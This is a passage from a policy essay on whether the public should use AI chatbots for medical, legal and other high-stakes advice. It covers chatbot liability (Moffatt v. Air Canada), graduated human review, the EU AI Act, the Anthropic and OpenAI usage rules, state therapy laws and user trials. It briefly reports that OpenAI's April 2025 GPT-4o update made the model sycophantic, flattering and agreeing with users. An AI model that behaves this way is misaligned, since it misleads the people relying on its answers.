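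These are real lessons, though OpenAI was reporting on its own policy and most of them concern deliberate misuse. The report doesn't cover how often people believed a wrong medical answer, and OpenAI could hardly have found out from GPT-3 while it kept medical advice off the platform. Supporters of wide access can cite that gap as proof that restriction prevents learning. In reply, supporters of restriction can point out that OpenAI learned all of this while it was still vetting applications, so the report is evidence for gradual release and not for the open release that followed.

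OpenAI now considers some of its early caution excessive. In 2019 it first released only a smaller version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, for fear of abuse. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the company's later explanation that it had expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden step. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and expects to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this account. The Decoder reported that he considers the staged release of GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment and thinks many safety experts appreciated the caution, given what people knew at the time.

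In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive also called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment (Altman, 2026). He promised to err on the side of caution under uncertainty and relax constraints as evidence accumulates. Three months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restated the approach. Because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, the company wants to combine testing before release with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

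The lessons in that July statement came from limited use inside OpenAI, before any wider release. In September, the company held back a different model because its researchers raised concerns, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from within. A company can evidently learn a lot without public use. Staff and assessors cannot show how a frightened patient reads an answer at home, but volunteers in a trial could.

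### Who pays for the lessons

Volunteers in a medical trial give consent and doctors monitor them for side effects, but the first users of a new chatbot usually get neither protection. An opinion article in The Hill complained that companies were using "all of us as guinea pigs without our consent" and argued that they should first have to prove their products safe, as drug makers must. Psychiatric Times (2025) called the release of ChatGPT reckless because OpenAI had presented it as a research tool in a beta test without enough stress testing beforehand.

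When Aaronson defended GPT in 2023, he knew of no death connected with ChatGPT. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until some concrete harm reached, say, 0.001% of the harm society accepts from cars, power saws and toasters. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 0.001% of that is less than one death. Aaronson plainly meant the figure as rhetoric, but if a court blamed ChatGPT for even one suicide, the harm would exceed his threshold.

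Developers could have learned some lessons without involving the public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without first testing it for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that staff had been discussing the risk "for a while". OpenAI might have learned the same thing by testing the model before the update, without exposing users to the problem.

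Learning from the public also depends on people noticing mistakes and reporting them, which will happen less often if users are poor judges of the output, as supporters of restriction claim. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1% of them wrong, and users recognise 10% of the errors. If one in 100 of those who notice an error reports it, the company receives ten reports for 10,000 wrong answers. It will hear about insults and absurdities, but seldom about a wrong dose that looks plausible.

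OpenAI could learn more from its users by having experts check a sample of their conversations, though wide access was supposed to make such reviewers unnecessary. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for another channel, through which the public could collectively report problems with a system already in use. This channel would help with faults that users can see.

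### Liability instead of restriction

The law can also let companies release chatbots and make them pay for the harm the chatbots cause. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is an example.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket, and a few days later bought another for the journey home.

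The chatbot's answer was wrong. Air Canada did not grant the reduction after travel, and the answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline explained this. Moffatt applied within the 90 days and sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused a refund.

Moffatt had to establish five things to prove negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal accepted all of them:

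1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. Its statement about the refund was misleading.
3. It had made the statement negligently, since it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

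Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed to the correct page, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It relied on its contract terms without producing them.

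The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The decision seems to contain two ten-dollar addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes add up to damages of 670.88 dollars.

The decision makes Air Canada, rather than its customers, responsible for checking the chatbot. Supporters of restriction ask who can judge an answer, but for some uses that matters less when the company is liable for mistakes, because it then has a financial reason to get the answer right.

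Lawyers have since come to see the case as less significant. In the week of the decision, McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) called it a milestone and an incremental development of the law. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says it made no new law and only applied familiar principles to a new technology. It says an English court would probably reason similarly. But it also says the law has not settled how much oversight of a generative chatbot is reasonable, how often a company must test it, which disclaimers work, or who is responsible when another firm supplies the AI.

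A commentary on Mondaq, a legal-article website, stresses that a Canadian small-claims decision does not bind American courts. It also argues that how much reason customers have to rely on a chatbot depends on how the company presents it. A customer who logs into her account and receives a specific payment deadline has more reason to trust the answer than someone who asks a public page for office hours. A general warning that answers may be wrong may therefore count for less when the customer has logged in.

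The same commentary points to harm that an accuracy score would not measure. A bank customer might tell a chatbot that she had not made a transfer and receive a polite, accurate reply. If the chatbot never passes her message to the department that handles disputes, she may lose rights even though it told her nothing false.

### Harm that nobody claims for

Moffatt's case was unusually easy to prove. Air Canada's staff revealed the error by refusing the refund, the screenshot preserved the chatbot's words, and the loss was the difference between two fares. By contrast, the woman with weak kidneys might feel worse over several weeks and blame her illness. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that he has no claim against his landlord, he may drop the matter and never learn that he had a case against either the landlord or the AI company.

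Using the earlier symbols and leaving false rejections aside, the expected harm from an answer is e(1 − c)L. If victims recover compensation for only a share q of that harm, the company pays

q × e(1 − c)L

If the company pays for only 5% of the losses its AI's errors cause, users bear the other 95%, and the company has too little reason to prevent those errors. People can't sue over errors they haven't noticed, so liability is weakest where errors are hardest to notice, which is also where supporters of restriction are most worried. Fines or a duty to look for errors could give the company more reason to act, since neither depends on a victim suing.

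A court may also be less willing to find that a user reasonably relied on a general-purpose chatbot than on an airline's. Air Canada was describing its own fares to its own customer. When ChatGPT answers a question about another company's medicine, its maker has already warned users that the output may be wrong.

The free-speech argument could narrow liability further. FIRE opposes lawsuits over the psychological effects of chatbots, and if courts agree, people harmed in that way could not win compensation, so it could not serve as an alternative to restricting access. It would still be consistent to protect chatbots when they express ideas and to hold their makers liable when the chatbots misstate a fare or a dose. But people in crisis, for whom the autonomy argument is already weaker, would then have neither a restriction to protect them nor a claim for damages.

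## The case for matching human review to the stakes

Supporters of graduated review would let a woman with weak kidneys ask a chatbot about her tablets, but a pharmacist or doctor would have to check the dose before she saw it. Restriction would stop her from asking, while under open access she would see the answer without anyone checking it. Under graduated review, poems and recipes would not need to be checked. European lawmakers, several American states and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude have adopted rules similar to graduated review, but most of them do not cover a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot at home.

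### Why severity counts for more than the error rate

A chatbot might be wrong in 1% of its answers on one subject and 20% on another. The damage from a wrong answer varies far more, from none for a bad rhyme to a death for a wrong drug dose. A limited number of reviewers will therefore usually prevent the most harm by checking the answers where a mistake could do the most damage.

A reviewer adds nothing by catching an error that users would have caught themselves. Catching an error beforehand also matters less if someone can repair the damage later.

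Both fit into the earlier rule that review is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs. Let u be the share of errors that users catch on their own, and p the share of the remaining errors that a professional catches. Let D be the full damage from an error, and m the share of that damage that someone can repair afterwards. With e as the error rate and k as the cost of a review, and leaving false rejections aside, reviewing an answer is worthwhile when

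e(1 − u)p × D(1 − m) > k

The left side is largest when errors are frequent, hard for users to notice, grave and irreversible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pharmacist's review of a chatbot's recommended dose costs $20. The chatbot gets 2% of doses wrong, patients notice 10% of those errors, and the pharmacist catches 80% of the ones patients miss. The average wrong dose causes $50,000 of harm, of which doctors can repair 10%. Reviewing a dose then prevents $648 of expected harm, far more than the review costs.

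The same chatbot gets 10% of its restaurant suggestions wrong, and a disappointing dinner costs $30. Diners notice half of the errors, and a food critic would catch 80% of the rest. A critic's review would therefore prevent an average of $1.20 of harm per suggestion. Checking the restaurant suggestions would waste money, even though they are five times as likely to be wrong.

By the same formula, with the other numbers unchanged, checking doses would remain worthwhile until the chatbot's error rate fell below about 0.06%. But if the pharmacist caught only 2% of the errors that patients missed, each review would prevent $16.20 of harm, so even checking a dose would not be worth the $20 cost.

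Some patients will give up if they have to pay a fee or wait two days for a pharmacist's review, and they may guess the dose instead. The harm from their guesses belongs in k, along with the pharmacist's wages. Review can therefore harm the people who most need an answer, even when it costs the clinic little.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union made oversight depend on risk in its AI Act of 2024. The Act imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 14 covers the people who oversee them. Their oversight has to be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which they use it. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to make it possible for them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

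- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

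Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank could not comply by giving the task to a clerk with no power to overrule the software.

These duties concern the conditions for good judgement, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider that explains automation bias in its manual and a deployer that trains its staff may both comply even if the staff then approve most of the wrong outputs. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects that people often cannot perform the oversight such rules assign to them.

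Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. Or it may be intended for use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people.

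Most of the uses in Annex III involve decisions that institutions make about people, and the list largely omits questions people ask on their own behalf. For example, a system that helps a judge interpret the law is high-risk, but one that helps a tenant decide whether to sue is not listed.

A general chatbot usually stays outside the high-risk category because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider that markets an all-purpose assistant has not specified drug dosing for patients with kidney disease as a use, even if thousands of patients use it for that. If another firm turns the assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, that firm gives it a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

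The patient at home is not a deployer either, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 26 therefore does not require anyone to appoint a competent overseer in her case. The Act entitles her to know that she is talking to a machine, but knowing this does not help her judge whether the dose is right.

EU lawmakers have postponed the start of the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Supporters of graduated review can therefore cite Article 14 as a model, but they can't yet point to its results.

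### Anthropic's rule for its customers

Anthropic's rules cover some of what Annex III leaves out, because they apply to personal advice as well as to decisions by institutions. Anthropic has changed these rules several times.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) set two requirements for businesses that used its models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified professional in the field had to review any content before consumers received it, and the business had to disclose that it was using AI. The company also asked users in general to verify the models' responses independently. It prohibited businesses from automating decisions about loans, jobs and housing.

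In 2024, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* broadened the basis for the rule by introducing the category of "high-risk use cases", in which a decision may have significant consequences for individuals and requires specialised expertise. Examples included products built on Anthropic's models that affect healthcare decisions or legal guidance.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (August 2025) then narrowed the category. The company explained that its requirements for human oversight and disclosure applied only to "consumer-facing" outputs, not to dealings between businesses. This made some sense, because a bank's analyst is more likely than its customer to be an informed user, but whether a consumer sees an output is a poor measure of the stakes. A job applicant may never see the ranking that Claude gives a recruiter, even though it can keep him from getting the job.

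The current policy, in force since 12 November 2026, largely solves that problem. It requires a qualified reviewer for decisions as well as advice, so somebody now clearly has to review the recruiter's ranking, even though the applicant never reads it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced seven broad high-risk categories with 11 specific areas. These include law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits and legal status. The list overlaps heavily with Annex III, but it also covers telling an individual what to do in a legal dispute, which investments to buy or how much of a medicine to take.

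Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" the recommendation, have the authority to change it and remain responsible for its accuracy, but it does not define a meaningful review. A doctor who approves 400 answers in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough for a question about sunscreen and too little for one about a patient on nine medicines.

Parts of the policy closely match review to the harm a mistake could do. Where the law allows, a recommendation wholly in a person's favour needs no human review if it is to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a health service, or grant or continue a public benefit. A partial approval still needs review. This makes sense because a woman who wrongly loses a benefit may be unable to pay her rent, while the agency bears the cost if she wrongly receives one.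 But if the agency later demands the money back, a decision that looked favourable may leave her in debt.

The company also applies different rules to hardware that Claude controls. Household devices are exempt if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. For a device that gives a patient drugs, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it at any time. Nobody has to approve each action, but the device itself or a separate controller, not the model, must enforce any safety limits, such as a maximum dose. Such a limit still works when the person monitoring the device is looking elsewhere.

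The policy has become looser in one area. The previous version required human review of automatically generated content for publication, including journalism, but Rijo found that the high-risk list no longer includes this use. A false news report seldom harms one reader as much as a wrong dose harms one patient, but it can reach a million readers, and a rule based on the harm to each individual will underestimate the total. Anthropic still prohibits spreading false information about health, but it no longer requires a human editor to check automated health articles for honest mistakes.

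Enforcing this is difficult. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation, and Rijo notes that it can now act on suspicion alone. But the company cannot tell from a clinic's exchanges with Claude whether a doctor read an answer before the clinic sent it on. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk calls self-regulation through contracts a positive step. It also asks how Anthropic's safety teams will enforce the terms, and whether governments need to regulate as well.

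### OpenAI's rule, and what it did not change

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI published a revised policy that banned using its services for advice that requires a licence unless a professional is involved. Some news reports and many social media posts then claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health AI work, replied publicly that this was not a new change to the terms and that the model's behaviour remained the same.

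The documents support him on the wording. A copy of OpenAI's policy printed on 3 October 2025 already contains the same prohibition, almost four weeks before the revision that supposedly introduced it.

The confusion was understandable because the 2025 wording did not specify who was providing the advice. A patient who asked ChatGPT for a dose could have wondered whether she was breaking the rules. The November 2026 wording removes that doubt by covering only people who build or offer tools for others. OpenAI also forbids users to state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

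OpenAI is vaguer than Anthropic about what the professional must do, requiring only "appropriate involvement". Suppose a doctor helps a clinic design a chatbot, tests it on 200 questions and never checks the answers it gives patients. The clinic could argue that her involvement was appropriate under OpenAI's rule. But it would break Anthropic's rule if the chatbot recommended doses, because nobody reviewed those recommendations before patients received them.

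OpenAI's separate rule against automating high-stakes actions without human review covers submissions as well as decisions, but it does not require the reviewer to be qualified. If an AI agent prepares a tenant's court filing and the tenant looks it over before it goes to the court, he may count as the human reviewer, even if he can't tell whether the filing helps or ruins his case.

Neither company's rules provide a reviewer for a patient who asks a chatbot at home. Anthropic's policy applies to individuals who use its app, but a rule about advice "delivered" to an individual makes little sense when the same person asks the question and receives the answer. In practice, the patient would have to find her own pharmacist to check the answer.

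Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. It is reasonable to expect people to know that a chatbot can be wrong, but knowing this does not help a patient work out which of its answers are wrong.

### State laws on therapy and false credentials

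Several American states have concentrated on therapy, where a mistake can be grave and a distressed user may be badly placed to notice it.

Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public under the act, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. A therapist may still use AI to schedule appointments, handle bills, keep notes and look for referrals. If she uses it with recordings or transcripts of sessions, she needs the client's written consent. She may also have AI draft a treatment plan if she reviews and approves it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect a client's emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically.

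Illinois therefore allows AI to help with paperwork, requires review of treatment plans and bans therapeutic conversation by AI even when a therapist supervises it. One reason to ban supervised conversation is that review before release works better for a single recommendation. A therapist can read and correct a treatment plan, but to review a conversation in the same way, she would have to approve every reply while the client waited. She would gain little over talking to the client herself.

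A therapist could instead read the transcript afterwards, and monitors could interrupt if a conversation showed signs of danger. Both are weaker protections because the client reads the replies before anyone can step in. Whether they are enough for therapy depends on how quickly a bad conversation does harm, and the Illinois legislature chose not to take that risk.

Nevada's law, also from 2025, is aimed more directly at AI companies. It bars them from claiming that a system can provide mental or behavioural healthcare, and from programming one to do so. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but must check what it produces. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont addressed AI therapy in 2026. Utah, by contrast, has run pilots that let AI handle some prescriptions.

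California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is behind an AI's advice. If a chatbot gives the woman with weak kidneys the wrong dose, its maker breaks this law if the chatbot calls itself a doctor, but not if it gives the same advice without the title.

Such a law can still reduce harm. People probably check an answer less carefully when they think it comes from a doctor than when they know it comes from a machine, so removing the title may help them catch a larger share of errors, though not the errors they are unable to recognise.

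Pennsylvania filed a complaint in May 2026 against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk with invented characters. The state alleged that some characters presented themselves as licensed medical professionals. False credentials are much easier to police than bad advice, because a state can prove the false claim from the transcript without showing that the advice was wrong or that anyone followed it.

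A New York Senate bill, S7263, takes a broader approach. As introduced, it would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive responses that would count as unlicensed practice of a profession, such as medicine or law, if a person gave them. The owner could not avoid liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine.

### Information and advice

All of these rules require someone to decide which answers are high-stakes, and critics doubt that anyone can do so reliably. The same chatbot answers questions about cooking, rashes and job loss, sometimes in one conversation, and there is no sharp line between information and advice.

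Anthropic's exemption for general information is a good test of the objection. Suppose a clinic has built a chatbot on Claude and the woman with weak kidneys asks it four questions:

- "How does this drug work?" The answer is general information, so nobody has to review it.
- "What is the usual adult dose?" This too is general information.
- "My doctor halved my dose. Why?" The policy exempts explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given.
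- "My kidneys work at a quarter of the normal rate. How much can I take?" The answer is a dose recommendation for an individual, so a qualified person must review it.

The question about the usual adult dose is the most dangerous of these for her, but the clinic doesn't have to review the answer. It has to pay a reviewer only when she mentions her kidneys, which is also when the chatbot gets the information it needs to find a safe dose.

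The rule could therefore encourage worse answers. A careful pharmacist would ask about kidney disease before naming a dose, but a clinic that wants to save money has a reason to stop its chatbot from asking, because an answer that ignores the patient's circumstances counts as general information.

Defenders of graduated review can fix this rule by requiring any general answer about doses to name the people for whom the usual dose is unsafe, and by exempting such warnings from review. The woman would then learn that she needs individual advice, even if she didn't think to mention her kidneys. This works for well-known exceptions, which drug leaflets already list. It works less well for legal questions, where the answer may depend on a detail that the tenant didn't think to mention and the chatbot didn't ask about.

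Supporters of this approach can also point out that other institutions work with similarly vague boundaries. Staff in American courts may explain which form a person needs but may not advise her whether to sue, and they have to use their judgement when a question falls in between. Courts don't respond to this uncertainty by forbidding staff to help or by letting them practise law. A regulator could treat doubtful cases as high-stakes and accept that people will review some answers that didn't need review.

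The cost of matching human review to the stakes depends on how well a company can sort its users' questions. Its software would have to flag high-stakes questions automatically, much as AI companies' safeguards already block some answers about cyberattacks. Suppose that one question in 1,000 is high-stakes, and that the software flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Out of a million questions, it would send reviewers 950 high-stakes ones and 19,980 that did not need review, and it would miss 50 high-stakes ones.

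If each review costs $20, the company would spend about $441 for every high-stakes answer that a professional reviewed. In the earlier example, reviewing a dose prevented $648 of harm, so the system would still be worthwhile if the other high-stakes answers were like that one. But if the software wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary questions, the cost would rise to about $1,070, more than the benefit. These numbers are invented, but when high-stakes questions are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can use up most of the reviewers' time.

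High-stakes questions may be much more common than one in 1,000. If so, false alarms would matter less and the company would need far more reviewers.

### Specialised products and general ones

A rule may also draw a clear line in the wrong place. The AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. Illinois exempts self-help and educational materials that don't claim to offer therapy, although it defines therapy so broadly that whether general chatbots are exempt is arguable. OpenAI sets rules for people who build tools for others. Under each rule, a product made for a serious purpose is subject to stricter requirements than a general chatbot, even if both give the same answer.

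Requiring human review of every answer may push people towards a less suitable product. A kidney charity might build a dosing assistant, restrict it to approved guidelines and test it on patients' questions. If the charity can't afford a pharmacist to review every answer, it has to close the assistant. The patients then ask a general chatbot, which may never have been tested this way for patients like them and may give worse answers.

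Defenders can reply that a specialised product invites more trust. Someone who opens an app called a dosing assistant has good reason to think its maker has checked the doses, so she is less likely to look for errors. A company that encourages people to rely on its answers should do more to make those answers reliable. A Canadian tribunal used the same reasoning when it held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about the airline's fares.

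The reply justifies a heavier duty for the charity, but it is a weak reason to place no duty on the general chatbot. People also trust general chatbots with serious questions, and the companies know it. A wrong dose does the same damage to the woman with weak kidneys whichever product she used. A policy based on severity should depend on the answer she receives, and on the maker's description of the product only so far as it affects how carefully she checks.

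New York's bill comes closer to this, because it applies to what a chatbot tells people, regardless of what its maker designed it for. But its test is whether a licensed professional would have had to give the advice, so a correct answer could create liability as well as a wrong one. A cautious company might block most medical and legal questions from New Yorkers, including many whose answers would have helped them. That would be close to the restriction that graduated review was supposed to avoid.

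A company could avoid both problems by offering a reviewed answer instead of blocking the question. The general chatbot would detect that the patient was asking for an individual dose, give her the safe general information and pass the question to a pharmacist. Someone would have to pay the pharmacist, and the patient would have to be willing to wait. She might not wait if a competing chatbot would answer immediately, so the arrangement would work better if every company had to offer it.

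## Can members of the public judge what an AI tells them?

If patients could judge a chatbot's answers themselves, there would be less need for it to pass their questions to a pharmacist. Supporters of restriction and supporters of graduated review both doubt that patients can. The evidence mostly supports this doubt, but people who ask a chatbot for medical advice also make mistakes that have little to do with spotting errors. They leave out facts the chatbot needs, and they often fail to use a correct answer.

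### The Oxford trial

The clearest evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, which reports a randomised trial run in 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having a medical problem and decide what to do about it. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, such as a student getting a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action. Participants chose from five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the conditions they had considered, and the researchers compared these lists with lists from four other doctors.

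The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

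The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care.

The result on choice of care is more favorable to chatbots, which neither helped nor harmed people detectably. It is probably also the more important result, because a patient who goes to hospital in time does not need to know the name of her illness. All the groups did badly, choosing the right care about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

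The participants didn't seem to notice how little the chatbots had helped. Those who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

### Where the right answer got lost

A model that received the full scenario nearly always named a relevant condition. It did so much less often when a participant described the scenario to it:

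| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Out of every 100 cases, the models could identify a relevant condition in about 95 and included one in their replies to participants in about 69. Participants included one in their final answers in fewer than 35.

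Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations to find out why. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else.

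One missing detail could make the advice dangerous. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. The second participant saw only one answer, and nothing in it showed that another detail might have changed it.

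The models also made mistakes. Two gave correct advice at first but added wrong suggestions when the participant gave more details, and one recommended calling Australia's emergency number. Some participants recovered from such mistakes by steering the conversation back to their symptoms. One participant withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions, which is the kind of checking that supporters of restriction want to see.

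Most people, though, chose poorly from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Their own judgement therefore improved very little on picking at random from the models' suggestions.

### More than a failure to catch errors

The formula for the final error rate helps to separate these failures. Here, the model's error rate, e, is the share of conversations in which it never mentions a relevant condition. This rate was about 5% when the models had the full scenario and about 31% when participants described the symptoms. The 31% does not include participants' errors in judging what the models told them.

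The participants' final answers lacked a relevant condition in at least 65.5% of cases. Suppose that no participant ever made up for a model's omission, so that the catch rate c was zero. Then

0.31 + 0.69f = 0.655

and the false rejection rate f was about 50%. If some participants did make up for an omission, f was higher still. In other words, participants left out every relevant condition in at least half of the conversations in which the model had mentioned one.

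They may have lost the right answer among the other suggestions, rather than read it and disbelieved it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well chatbots advise patients on what care to seek, gives an example in which a dizzy user receives a long reply that mixes self-care advice with emergency warnings. Asking for more information would be most useful, but the chatbot's questions come at the very end. Such a reply may be medically sound throughout and still leave the reader unsure what to do next. Many people use chatbots at this stage. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench*, 41% of people who used AI for health information said that a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a professional.

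Even an informed user could forget to mention that her headache started suddenly. Being able to check an answer helps only once it arrives, and much of what went wrong in the trial happened before then. Participants who were more suspicious of the answers would still have left out the same details, and they might have rejected even more of the correct suggestions.

### Imaginary patients and old models

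Participants in the Oxford trial read about symptoms rather than experiencing them. Fear and pain might make a real patient's judgement worse, but someone with a real stomach ache knows where it hurts, so she may describe it better than the participants did. The scenarios also covered fairly common conditions, and people might do worse with rare ones.

The researchers also collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models are more capable. But when the 2024 models had all the facts, they already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly improve that part of the result. To improve it, a newer model would have to get more information from the patient or explain its answer better. The models had more room to improve at choosing the right care, which they got wrong 44% of the time on their own.

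Without human participants, developers can't easily test whether a new model has solved the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about a scenario's conditions, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores.

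### When the AI asks the questions

If patients leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter, the AI could ask about them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested this on people with real complaints. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini. One version worked much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, some with standard questions doctors learn in training and some with questions the model chose.

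The researchers checked whether the AI's five most likely diagnoses included the one the person reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let users lead. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the doctors' questions (77.5%) and the AI's own (72.1%).

This is good evidence that an interview can recover some of what users leave out, though people may have misreported their diagnoses. It doesn't show that users can judge the result, because Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the AI's list and not how people interpreted it. A person who receives five possible diagnoses still has to decide which to take seriously, and the Oxford participants were bad at choosing among suggestions.

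A second Google study, published in October 2026, looked at what people felt they had gained. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of helping adults in the Google Health app prepare for a doctor's appointment, a plain chatbot and an agent that led them through a series of steps. The agent asked about the visit and the patient's symptoms, explained what was likely to happen, answered questions, suggested topics to raise and wrote a summary. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any difference came from the researchers' instructions.

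In surveys after the conversation, 73.8% of the agent's users said they felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the plain chatbot's users. The shares who felt confident that they knew what to ask were 81.4% and 67.1%. Three primary care doctors, who did not know which version they were reading, judged 67.2% of the agent's conversations comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the chatbot's. Their safety ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

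The researchers randomised 5,960 adults, but only 802 had a conversation that counted for the analysis, and the doctors rated only conversations in which the patient had finished the whole process. People whom the AI confused or annoyed may have left before then.

Tan and colleagues also had no group that prepared without AI, so their study can't show that a chatbot is better than a notepad or a search engine. They didn't measure health outcomes either, and only 59 people who answered the follow-up survey had seen a clinician by then. Most importantly for the question of judgement, they didn't test whether patients noticed mistakes, although the doctors withheld a good safety rating from at least one step in about 6% of the agent's conversations.

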